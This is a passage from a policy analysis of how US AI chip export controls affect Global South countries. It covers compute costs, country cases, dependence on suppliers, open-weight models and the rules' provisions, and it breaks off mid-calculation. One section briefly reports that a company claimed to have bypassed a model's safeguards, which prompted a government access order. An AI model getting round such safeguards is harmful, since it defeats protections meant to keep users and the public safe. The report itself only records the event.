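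Income alone does not account for the gap. Middle-income countries other than China and India produce 15% of the world's output, according to the World Bank, but have 1% of the listed supercomputing capacity. Critics of the controls could reasonably suspect that American policy is holding these countries back.

### The gap before the controls

The first census helps to test that suspicion because the researchers collected their data shortly before BIS extended its licence requirement well beyond China. Even that extension covered only one of the 13 Compute South countries, Saudi Arabia. Companies in Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had been free to import A100s for three years, yet the big providers' cloud regions there still offered only the 2017 chip. Lehdonvirta and colleagues concluded that export controls could not explain why countries other than China also had mostly older GPUs.

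The people they interviewed offered commercial explanations. New chips go first to North America, where Nvidia has its strongest distribution. Few cloud customers train large models, so providers would rather build a few very large clusters than spread the same chips around the world. A developer in Santiago or Nairobi can usually send a training job to an American data centre with no significant loss of performance. Distance matters more when running a model, because a voice assistant becomes annoying if every answer has to cross an ocean, and this is why older chips had spread more widely than new ones. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins later concluded in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (2025) that great-power rivalry has less influence than other forces on where American and Chinese companies build their cloud regions.

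If slow distribution were the only cause of the gap, the gap should close by itself. The number of countries with training hardware rose from 17 to 24 between the two censuses, although the second covered more providers. But an early lead can also last, because researchers gather where the big clusters are and providers then build the next cluster where the researchers are.

China shows what happens when export controls do limit access to chips. In 2023 it had money, electricity, engineers and 27 cloud regions with GPUs, more than the United States, but none of those regions had an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Demand on that scale already existed, but the law kept sellers from meeting it openly. Most buyers in Peru or Ghana can order an H100 without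 resorting to smuggling.

### The price of chips and the price of money

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. That works out to $30,000 to $50,000 and about 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per installed GPU. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimated that training a usable national model for Brazil or Mexico would cost $8 million to $14 million on H100s, but $19 million to $32 million on older A100s.

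Chips cost roughly the same everywhere, which undermines the popular idea that poorer countries might catch up by using cheap electricity to produce computing power for export. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, the World Bank economist Lokshin (2026) modelled this trade for 85 countries. Hardware made up about 90% of the cost of an hour's computing, so production costs differed between countries by only 12% to 20%. Kyrgyzstan was potentially the cheapest producer, but it had 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and virtually no foreign investment in the industry. Malaysia, India and Brazil attracted the most such investment among developing countries, although their costs were only middling.

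The cost of borrowing matters far more than the price of electricity. Suppose an American cloud company borrows at 8% a year and a local operator in a poorer country at 18%. On a $25,000 chip, Epoch AI's estimate of an H100's price in 2022, the difference is $2,500 a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about $0.29 an hour, which matches the figure in Lokshin's paper for a gap of ten percentage points. It is about four times the entire difference in electricity cost among the twenty cheapest producers. For an operator with 10,000 chips, the extra cost is $25 million a year.

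Lokshin's model also includes what buyers will pay to avoid computing in countries they don't trust with their data. Once it accounts for this distrust among customers in rich countries, low-cost developing countries lose nearly all their export potential. Lokshin concludes that, more than cheap power, these countries lack "institutional credibility", which includes enforceable data laws, dependable electricity contracts and good political relations with the buyers.

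Kyrgyzstan is a less clear-cut example than it looks, because it belongs to one of the groups of countries for which BIS has required licences since November 2023. But Armenia also belongs to one of these groups, and investors are installing 50,000 GPUs there as part of a $4 billion project. A licence requirement evidently does not rule out a large data centre if the project has foreign capital and the US government is willing to license the chips.

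### Electricity, skills and customers

A data centre needs reliable electricity, even where electricity is cheap. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes fairly stable grids in North Africa, Kenya and South Africa, though South Africa has a history of scheduled blackouts. It describes daily power cuts in much of West and Central Africa. Operators there have to buy generators and fuel as well as chips. A GPU that sits idle during a power cut still costs its owner interest and loses value as faster GPUs come out.

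The World Bank's list of barriers to private investment includes high entry costs, weak energy and digital networks, too few local customers, uncertain regulation and a lack of people who know how to run cloud systems. Several of these barriers make one another worse. For example, engineers leave for countries that have machines to work on, and investors then avoid the countries they left. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) is highly critical of American power over chips and counts export controls among the instruments of coercion. Yet it concedes that the barriers in the poorest countries are "not principally regulatory but material".

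Weak local demand is probably the most underrated of these causes. Most countries outside the arms-embargo group can rent computing power from American cloud companies without importing any chips. If import permission were the main obstacle, companies in poor countries would rent heavily this way. But lower-middle-income countries bought only 2% of American cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries almost none. Ereli cites a UN Development Programme estimate that about 5% of people in many low-income countries use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in high-income ones. Using a chatbot doesn't require a local data centre, so much of that difference must come from income, connectivity, language and education.

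Small buyers may also have trouble getting chips even when they can afford them. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* of November 2026, and the five largest American owners increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% to 71% in less than two years. A manufacturer with too few chips has a reason to favour a customer who orders hundreds of thousands every year over a university that wants two hundred. But Nvidia does not disclose how it divides its supply, so the evidence that it favours large customers is indirect.

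### Malaysia, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Most buyers in all five countries needed no licence until November 2026, when BIS added Malaysia to its list. Differences between the countries before then must have other causes.

Malaysia had a single cloud region with V100s in the 2023 census. Notebookcheck reports that it imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, a third more than in all of 2024. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese companies spending billions of dollars on huge data centres there, which strain local resources. Not all of the hardware stayed in Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Still, the missing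 servers are worth much less than the GPUs Malaysia imported. Malaysia, a middle-income country with foreign investors and land near Singapore, was therefore able to leave the Compute South within two years.

**India** has a large home market and many engineers, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all operate cloud regions there, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records. Google has committed $15 billion, and the government has budgeted $1.25 billion for its own AI programme. Capital is the main limit on the government's programme, whose entire budget would pay for about a third of the 100,000-GPU cluster that *Sovereign by necessity* calls the working unit of frontier computing.

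Kenya and Nigeria have the same right to buy American chips, but their power supplies are very different. Kenya's relatively stable grid has helped it attract data-centre investment on the order of a billion dollars. Nigeria has many more potential customers and is one of the four countries that hold most of Africa's data centres, but it lies in the region where power cuts happen daily. Repealing every American chip rule would do little for an operator in Lagos who can't keep the machines running.

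South Africa has 64 of Africa's more than 140 data centres, and Microsoft opened a cloud region there in 2019. Most South African companies have never needed an export licence. Yet in October 2023 only one of the country's three cloud regions offered GPUs, and those were V100s, an older model. The commercial explanation fits best, because the providers were already in the country and could legally have installed newer chips but chose not to. Scheduled blackouts may also have played a part.

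### Where would the cap have mattered?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let about 120 countries each import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years. At the prices above, that many GPUs would have cost $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, and running them would have taken 65 to 90 megawatts of power. Even the small-purchase exemption, about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, would have cost $50 million to $85 million to use in full. Few organisations in low-income countries have that much to spend on computers.

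The estimates below use the same cost and power figures. They overstate the number of GPUs if some of the money goes to other things.

| Project or purchase | Rough number of GPUs | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's GPU imports, January to April 2025 ($6.45 billion) | 129,000–215,000 | 2.6–4.3 |
| Malaysia's GPU imports, April 2025 alone ($2.74 billion) | 55,000–91,000 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Armenia's planned installation | 50,000 | 1 |
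| India's government AI programme ($1.25 billion) | 25,000–42,000 | 0.5–0.8 |
| A $1 billion data centre in Kenya | 20,000–33,000 | 0.4–0.7 |
| All of Kyrgyzstan's data-centre capacity (5 megawatts) | 2,800–3,800 | Under 0.1 |

Malaysia imported more in one month than the cap would have allowed in three years. Its plans were even larger. The analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, that the country had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. That would be enough for well over a million GPUs if all of it were used for AI chips.

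The cap did not count chips owned by validated companies, so Google's $15 billion investment in India could still have gone ahead. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the rule to hurt projects in India, Brazil, the Middle East and the Malaysian state of Johor. But it thought total chip shipments might barely fall, because big American cloud companies would take over or move the planned capacity.

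Most of the capped countries were far from reaching the cap. Full allowances for all 120 would have added up to six million GPUs. The world's stock was equivalent to just over 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If countries other than the United States and China held about 18% of that, they had the equivalent of some 2.7 million H100s between them, including those in exempt allies such as Japan and Britain. As a group, the capped countries could not have used their full allowance, though a handful of them reached their caps almost at once.

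### What the critics can answer

Critics reasonably reply that these averages hide the countries with the most to lose. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that calling the rule harmless because most data centres were in exempt countries "grossly understates the fallout" for Malaysia, India, Indonesia and others whose AI plans depended on more computing power. Malaysia's import figures support this argument, but they don't show that it applies to the whole Global South.

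Critics also argue that controls harm buyers even when their orders fall below any cap, because licences take time, compliance costs money and investors dislike uncertainty. The reasoning is sound. An operator that has built a data centre and signed a power contract loses money every week that the chips are late. Lawyers and record-keeping cost almost as much for 500 chips as for 5,000, so they burden small companies most. Data centres must also screen Chinese customers, even in countries whose buyers need no licence.

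The largest effect could be on investors, because borrowing costs weigh heavily on the price of computing. On Lokshin's figures, a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the cost of capital would cancel out the cheapest producer's entire electricity advantage over the twentieth-cheapest. If lenders in São Paulo or Jakarta now charge that much more because BIS might refuse a licence, the controls do real damage even without blocking any shipments. Egan (2025), who supports American leadership in AI, gives a reason lenders might do this. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan writes that the caps, though abandoned, "sent a clear signal" that Washington was willing and able to control other countries' access.

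No study appears to have measured any of this, whether by comparing interest rates on data-centre loans in countries with and without a licence requirement or by counting the projects that investors dropped because of the rules. The November 2026 rule has been in force for just over two weeks, which is too short to yield figures on delays or refusals. The postponement of Brazil's public supercomputer is not evidence of the rule's effect, because the organisers announced it before BIS filed the rule.

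The limited evidence from 2025 points the other way. Foreign investment in data centres worldwide passed $310 billion that year, and the three developing countries that received the most had all been under a published cap for the first months of the year. Malaysia's imports rose steeply between January and April. Some of that rise may have been a rush to beat the May deadline, which would itself be an effect of the rule, and investment might have been even higher without the threat of caps. But if the caps deterred investors from the main data-centre hubs, the effect was too small or too brief to show in the totals.

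A better test would compare similar countries where one needs licences and the other doesn't. Egypt, which has needed licences since 2023, has 13 data centres, while Morocco, which has not needed them, has 14. Egypt's economy is much larger, so we might expect it to have more. But many of these data centres are older than the controls, and the counts don't show how many AI chips are inside. Chip counts for such pairs of countries, before and after November 2023, would be more useful here than another global map.

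The best-supported claim is that controls matter more as a country grows. In October 2023, the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none of which had GPUs. Its buyers began to need American licences a month later, but this made little difference to what the public cloud there could offer. By May 2025 it was negotiating for 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year, ten times the three-year cap, and the plan depended on an agreement with President Trump. The Emirates had the money and the electricity, so American permission had become the main constraint. Malaysia has now reached the same point, and Brazil and India may soon reach it too.

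## How could restricted access to chips make countries more dependent?

Critics argue that a country suffers lasting damage when its computing plans depend on American permission. A country that can't buy chips freely rents computing power from foreign companies instead. Payments and data then go abroad, local engineers gain less experience, and the available models work poorly in local languages. If the supplier raises its prices, changes the terms or leaves, the country has no alternative.

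The economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had gained influence over its smaller trading partners. In 1945 he proposed that a country depends on a supplier if losing that supplier would hurt and finding another would be hard. Kenya buys most of its cars abroad, but no foreign carmaker could extract much from it by threatening to stop selling, because Kenya could buy from others. Advanced chips are harder to replace because one company designs most of them and one government controls their export.

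### Who rents because of the controls?

Most companies in the Global South that rent computing power would rent it under any export policy. Suppose a start-up in Bogotá needs 100 GPUs for two weeks a year. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, renting them would cost about $67,000 a year. Buying them would cost about $4 million, at $40,000 for each GPU and its share of the data centre.

Buying makes more financial sense for an operator that keeps its GPUs busy all year. Renting would cost about $17,500 per GPU each year, so buying pays off in a little over two years, before interest and electricity. Few organisations use chips this heavily, apart from cloud companies, national laboratories and some governments. Export controls can force these organisations to rent chips they would otherwise buy. The first step of the critics' argument therefore holds for a small group of buyers in a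 small group of countries, though those buyers include many of the projects that governments call "sovereign".

The United States can also control access to rented computing power. Wiley Rein's lawyers think the November 2026 rule materially narrows BIS's old position that cloud computing is not an export. A Brazilian company can still rent as much as it can afford, but the new limit on serving Chinese companies shows that Washington can extend its controls from hardware to cloud services, even after leaving those services unrestricted for seventeen years.

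### Where do the money and the data go?

Rent paid to Amazon or Microsoft leaves the country, as critics say, but so does most of what a local owner spends. Hardware accounts for most of the cost in Lokshin's model, and a Brazilian owner has to buy that hardware from Nvidia and other foreign suppliers. An American data centre in São Paulo still pays for Brazilian electricity and labour. Local ownership mainly keeps the operator's profit, and decisions about reinvesting it, in Brazil. That can be worth a good deal, but much less than the whole rental bill.

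Data raise a harder problem, because storing them locally may not keep them under local law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with the right court order can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever its servers are. They could therefore demand a São Paulo hospital's records from an American provider even if the records are stored in Brazil.

Customers can reduce this risk by encrypting their data and holding the keys themselves. Computers normally have to decrypt data before working on it, but recent GPUs, including the H100, can do this inside a protected area that the cloud company cannot read. Owning chips does not fully protect data either, since a ministry with 10,000 H100s would still send data abroad if its staff pasted documents into an American chatbot. Chip controls contribute to this risk only where they leave customers without a local provider.

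### Do renters learn less?

Customers who rent GPUs can still learn to design, train and adapt models, but it is the cloud company's staff who learn the separate skill of keeping the machines running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and most were hardware faults. Engineers who have dealt with hundreds of such faults can build the next cluster faster, and a country that only rents GPUs will have few of these engineers.

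India's experience with supercomputers complicates the argument. Indian engineers could not enter the room that held the country's Cray, so they learned little about its hardware. They learned more by building the Param supercomputer after the United States had refused or delayed the machines they wanted. The refusals and delays helped them build skills because India already had trained engineers and could buy ordinary processors. A country with neither would probably have gone without a supercomputer.

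The other reply is that countries can benefit from specialising. India built a large software services industry on foreign processors, operating systems and databases, and few Indians think it should have waited for domestic ones. A Kenyan company may likewise earn more from a good crop-advice service running on rented machines than from a badly used data centre. But the risk of specialising goes unnoticed until the supplier restricts access, when the country has customers and application developers but nobody who can replace the machines they depend on.

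### Languages

Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and their developers choose tokens that suit the languages they have the most text in. A sentence in Burmese or Amharic can therefore take several times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, so users who pay by the token pay more. They also often get worse answers.

The shortage of chips explains little of this. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, covers five African languages. It has about 0.4 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 2.4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total for one pass through the text is:

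6 × 0.4 billion × 2.4 billion ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a single chip would need about four hours to finish the training run. Even if the developers repeated the run many times, they could have rented enough computing power for the price of a few laptops, but text in isiXhosa or Hausa was much harder to find.

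A small model like this is far weaker than the best general models, and building a frontier model around African languages would take a great many chips. So the critics have a point about who decides which languages the most capable models serve well. For most languages, though, more text and better tests would help sooner than permission to import GPUs.

### Two data centres in São Paulo

The exemption for American-owned buyers in the November 2026 rule is the clearest example of controls affecting ownership. Suppose two companies each want 2,000 GPUs in São Paulo, one Brazilian and the other owned by an American cloud company. The American-owned company's supplier ships the chips and reports the transaction to BIS, while the Brazilian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement also covers transfers within the five countries,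 so the Brazilian company can't avoid it by buying used machines locally.

The rule is too new for anyone to know how long a licence usually takes. In this hypothetical example, it arrives three months after the Brazilian company finishes its building. The project costs $80 million, including $30 million for things other than chips. The company borrows at 18%, while its American competitor borrows at 8%. Both would rent out their GPUs 60% of the time at $2 an hour.

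| Disadvantage of the Brazilian company | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the idle building | $30 million × 18% × ¼ year | $1.4 million, once |
| Delayed rental income | 2,000 GPUs × 2,190 hours × 60% × $2 | $5.3 million, once |
| Dearer borrowing | $80 million × 10 percentage points | $8 million, every year |

The delay therefore costs up to $6.7 million, and somewhat less in practice, because chips that arrive later also wear out later. More expensive borrowing costs more than that every year, and did before BIS wrote the rule. On these assumptions, the exemption makes an already unequal contest more unequal. The licence requirement would matter much more if BIS refused the licence, or if the American company won customers simply because it could promise a delivery date.

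It would also matter more if banks lent less, as they may already be doing in Malaysia. On 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for upcoming data-centre projects had stopped. This is the most direct sign so far that the threat of controls can hold up investment. But it is the impression of a few bankers, and a smuggling investigation was also worrying the industry at the time. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns.

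*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (around US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on demand from Chinese companies are most at risk. American-owned operators in Johor share this risk because, although they can import chips without a licence, the limit on supplying Chinese companies applies to them too. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. An American owner would need a licence for such a contract above the threshold.

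A local company in Malaysia or Brazil can apply for licences and accept the delay. It can also lease its building to an American tenant that brings its own chips, and earn rent. Or it can sell itself to a company headquartered in the United States, after which its purchases qualify for the exemption. Leasing and selling both put the chips under American ownership, even if officials never refuse a licence application. In the announcement, BIS described its wider aim as "promoting the global adoption of American technology", and the exemption serves that aim well.

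Brazil will probably have plenty of computing power but fewer local owners of it. The number of chips in the country need not fall, and Brazilian customers need not lose access to them. Renting may even become cheaper if American companies build enough capacity. The exemption favours American companies rather than rich countries in general, since a French or Japanese cloud company in São Paulo needs a licence just as a Brazilian one does. The loss of local ownership should trouble critics concerned about digital colonialism more than those concerned only about access.

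### The withdrawal of June 2026

Critics had warned that an American supplier could cut off its customers, and an example came this summer, though it involved AI models rather than chips. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5.

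Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

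Access came back in stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Users worldwide regained Fable 5 through Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic said it would restore access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as it could. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners after the American organisations had regained theirs.

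The episode shows that access to a rented model can end within hours. The department acted by sending a letter to one company, so a customer in Lagos could not have learned of the risk by reading the regulations. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a similar order could cut off only foreigners.

The episode is weaker evidence of how much damage a withdrawal does. Customers had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, too little time to build much on it, and they could go back to an older Claude model. Anthropic's two statements don't break down the affected users by country or estimate their losses. The order also treated British and Kenyan engineers alike. It supports the critics' claim that Washington can withdraw technology, but not the idea that Washington sorts countries into North and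 South when it does.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities exist elsewhere. Anthropic's tests partly support this, since every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the software attack that had alarmed the government. But that was one narrow task, and the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, so officials could reasonably say that the restriction had worked.

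On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the US administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework behind such decisions was still unpublished in October, so foreign governments could not tell which models it covered or whether it would stop American companies from sharing models with them.

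Losing access to an ordinary service would hurt some customers more than losing access to a new AI model. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, had imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case did not involve chip controls, but the refiner depended on a supplier that answered to other governments.

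A company running an open-weight model on its own H100s would not have been affected on 12 June. But it could never have run Fable 5, a better model, because Anthropic does not publish its models' parameters. Renters lost Fable 5 for nineteen days and could use it the rest of the time. For most businesses, renting is still the better choice, provided they keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, though a ministry of defence or a central bank might decide otherwise.

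Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, shows how much a business can depend on one supplier. It is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and building products on it for clients such as banks. Economists recommend this kind of specialisation, but undoing it quickly would be expensive.

### Chinese chips and Chinese controls

The most obvious second supplier is Huawei, whose Ascend chips run AI models without Nvidia hardware. Brazil's federal data company, Serpro, is already negotiating to install Huawei equipment. A buyer with two possible suppliers can bargain with both, so by Hirschman's test even a somewhat inferior Chinese chip reduces dependence. But a buyer that switches entirely to Huawei still depends on one supplier, and it also has to adapt its software, because most AI programs are written for Nvidia's tools.

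Huawei has had trouble making enough chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and American rules also restrict China's supply of fast memory. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an incentive to give a low figure, and Huawei has since planned large increases.

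Chinese demand for American chips also suggests that China is unlikely to have many good chips left over for Brazil or Nigeria. *US Approves Over 879,000 AI Chips for Chinese Firms* (Mathrubhumi, 2026) reported on 20 November that Washington had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Approval does not guarantee delivery, however, and Beijing has at times discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips.

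The figure is also embarrassing for BIS. Four days before the report, BIS had filed a rule requiring licences for chips bound for Brazil because some of them might reach China. The two policies can coexist, since the chips approved for China are older than Nvidia's best and BIS reviews each application, but that doesn't help a Brazilian buyer who can't get a delivery date.

China restricts its own exports too. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals whose uses include the strong magnets in electric motors. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. India was not a party to the dispute, but Maruti Suzuki, the country's largest carmaker, ran short of magnets. The company cut its production target for its first electric car from about 26,500 to about 8,200 for the half-year to September.

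In October 2025 China went further and announced a rule much like the American one on foreign-made chips. Companies abroad would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing suspended the rule in November, before it took effect, as part of a truce with Washington, but kept the licences it had introduced in April.

Both governments have thus used their position in a supply chain against each other, and companies in third countries have been harmed as a result. A country that buys American chips and Chinese magnets may be safer than one that relies on a single power for everything, but a dispute between the two governments can still stop its factories.

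### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest way to escape this dependence, because nobody can recall a file that a customer has already downloaded. Local engineers can retrain the model on their own language and run it wherever they find suitable hardware. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has built its models for South-East Asian languages on open-weight ones from Google, Meta and, since late 2025, Alibaba, and could switch because it had several suppliers to choose from.

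Large models still need good chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven, and in practice a server with eight. At $40,000 per GPU, eight cost about $320,000. A good university could raise that, but serving a whole country would cost far more. A university in Brazil would also need an American licence for the server.

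A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, but has no guarantee of getting the next version. Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta or Google could stop publishing their models' weights at any time. A country that can retrain a model but not build one would then be left with technology that gradually became outdated. This is a much milder form of dependence than relying on a service that can be cut off.

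### The Gulf, India and shared machines

Gulf states have money to spend on data centres, which most African countries lack. The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion in November 2025 to expand AI in Africa, and the Emirati company G42 had earlier announced a large data centre in Kenya with Microsoft. But the Emirates need American licences for their own chips. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Kenyan customers of G42 therefore depend on a company that itself depends on the American government.

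India has less capital, but it offers software that other governments can keep running and alter without its permission. For example, a Bangalore institute publishes MOSIP, an open-source system for national identity records that countries such as the Philippines and Morocco have adopted. A similar approach could work for AI software and language data. It would not solve the problem of restricted access to chips, because India also buys its best chips from Nvidia.

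Neighbouring countries could also share machines. If five universities in different countries each needed 500 GPUs for ten weeks a year and bought their own, they would need 2,500 GPUs, which would cost about $100 million and stand idle for four-fifths of the time. If they took turns, they would need only 500 GPUs, at a cost of about $20 million. European countries have bought supercomputers together to share in this way since 2018.

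The partners in a shared cluster would have to agree on which country hosts it, and the host could later cut off the others' access. Their choice would also affect whether they need an American licence, since a cluster in Brazil would require one and a cluster in Argentina normally would not. Latin American institutions led by Chile's national AI centre have already pooled data and expertise for a regional language model, Latam-GPT, but they trained the first version on Amazon's cloud and so still depended on an American company for computing power.

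### Does denial push countries towards China?

Many American opponents of the controls argue that a country that can't buy chips from Nvidia will buy them from Huawei. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the argument, makes it too. RANE, a risk consultancy, makes a similar argument about AI models, warning that limits on releasing American models could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

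The recent evidence on chips is mixed. Brazil's talks with Huawei came soon after the rule, but Chinese cloud companies were already winning Brazilian customers on price. In Malaysia, a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that a local project would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and the ministry withdrew the statement a day later. The government has since told its data centres to follow American rules. It evidently still worries more about losing Nvidia's chips than about getting Huawei's. China's own chip shortage also makes threats to switch to Chinese suppliers less credible, at least from buyers who need tens of thousands of chips soon.

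The argument is stronger for models. China can supply an open-weight model to a million new users as easily as to ten, and none of them needs a licence to download it. A developer in Jakarta who lost access to Fable 5 in June could have had a Chinese model running the same weekend. Once a company has retrained a Chinese model on its own data and built a product around it, an American model has to be noticeably better and reliably available for the company to switch back.

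## Do the critics separate frontier training from everyday use?

Both sides in this dispute talk about "access to AI", a phrase that covers activities with very different chip needs. A pupil needs only a phone to ask a chatbot for help, while a company training a frontier model needs up to several hundred thousand chips in one of the world's largest data centres. A limit on chip imports can therefore prevent the company from training its model without affecting the pupil's use of a chatbot. Some critics specify which kind of access they mean, and others don't. BIS drew the distinction carefully in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced, but has largely dropped it in the November 2026 rule, which is in force.

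### Five kinds of access

- Using a model that someone else runs, through a chatbot or a paid interface (an API, by which one company's software sends requests to another company's model). The user needs an internet connection and no AI chips.
- Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware. Small models work on a good laptop, and the largest need a server with eight or more data-centre GPUs.
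- Adapting an open-weight model to a language or a job by training it a little further.
- Training a mid-sized model from scratch, which takes one or two thousand chips for a couple of months.
- Training a frontier model, which now takes hundreds of thousands.

Adapting a model is far cheaper than building one. Suppose a health ministry retrains a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of medical text in its own language. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes:

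6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would finish in about 30 hours, and a server with eight of them in less than four. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 70,000 times as many as this job.

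Many of the uses development agencies hope for need little computing power. CSIS's *An Open Door* describes image-recognition models that spot crop disease or storm damage, and chatbots that answer questions about a school curriculum. Developers can build both by adapting open-weight models. Meta funded the paper and publishes several of the models it recommends, but the technical point is sound.

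### Which rule restricts which activity?

BIS said in the Diffusion Rule that it was placing no new restrictions on apps and APIs. It also did not restrict open-weight models, and it let developers retrain them using up to 2 × 10²⁵ further operations, or a quarter of the operations used in the original training if that was more. BIS called this a relatively small amount, but 2 × 10²⁵ operations is about seven times what DeepSeek-V3's entire training took.

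Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence. Above that, BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached its cap of 50,000, and then refuse them. BIS intended the cap to let buyers "develop any AI models short of the frontier".

BIS aimed its main restrictions at frontier training. Companies that bought chips under the exemption for allied countries had to promise not to rent customers outside the allied group enough computing power to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless BIS agreed. American cloud companies with the universal validation could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the group. By default, BIS would also refuse most requests to send the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations outside the group.

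The November 2026 rule makes fewer distinctions. BIS refers to computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and the licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has no stated minimum. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed several of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions. The only one the firm names as kept is for chip manufacturing, so the small-order exemption has presumably gone.

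| Access | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rules in force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot or API | No new restriction | No general restriction, but Washington ordered one company to cut off foreigners in June 2026 |
| Running an open-weight model | Free to download; about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year without a licence | Free to download; buyers in listed countries need a licence for the chips |
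| Adapting a model | As above, with a generous limit on retraining | As above, with no limit on retraining |
| Training a mid-sized model | Possible within the small-order exemption | Buyers in listed countries need a licence for the chips; most others can buy or rent freely |
| Training a frontier model | Country cap, limits on rental and on where companies could build | No cap; licences in listed countries, and for data centres that supply more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies |

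"Listed countries" here includes both the older groups, which contain Egypt and Pakistan, and the five countries named in November, where American-owned buyers are exempt. If BIS had put the Diffusion Rule into practice, buyers in Egypt and Pakistan could also have used the small-order exemption. Critics disliked that rule most, but for a Cairo hospital that wanted a single server, it would have been less restrictive than the rules before and after it.

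### What could 1,700 or 50,000 chips train?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. These were Nvidia's China version of the H100, with slower links between chips, so the same run on H100s should take no longer. With 1,700 of them:

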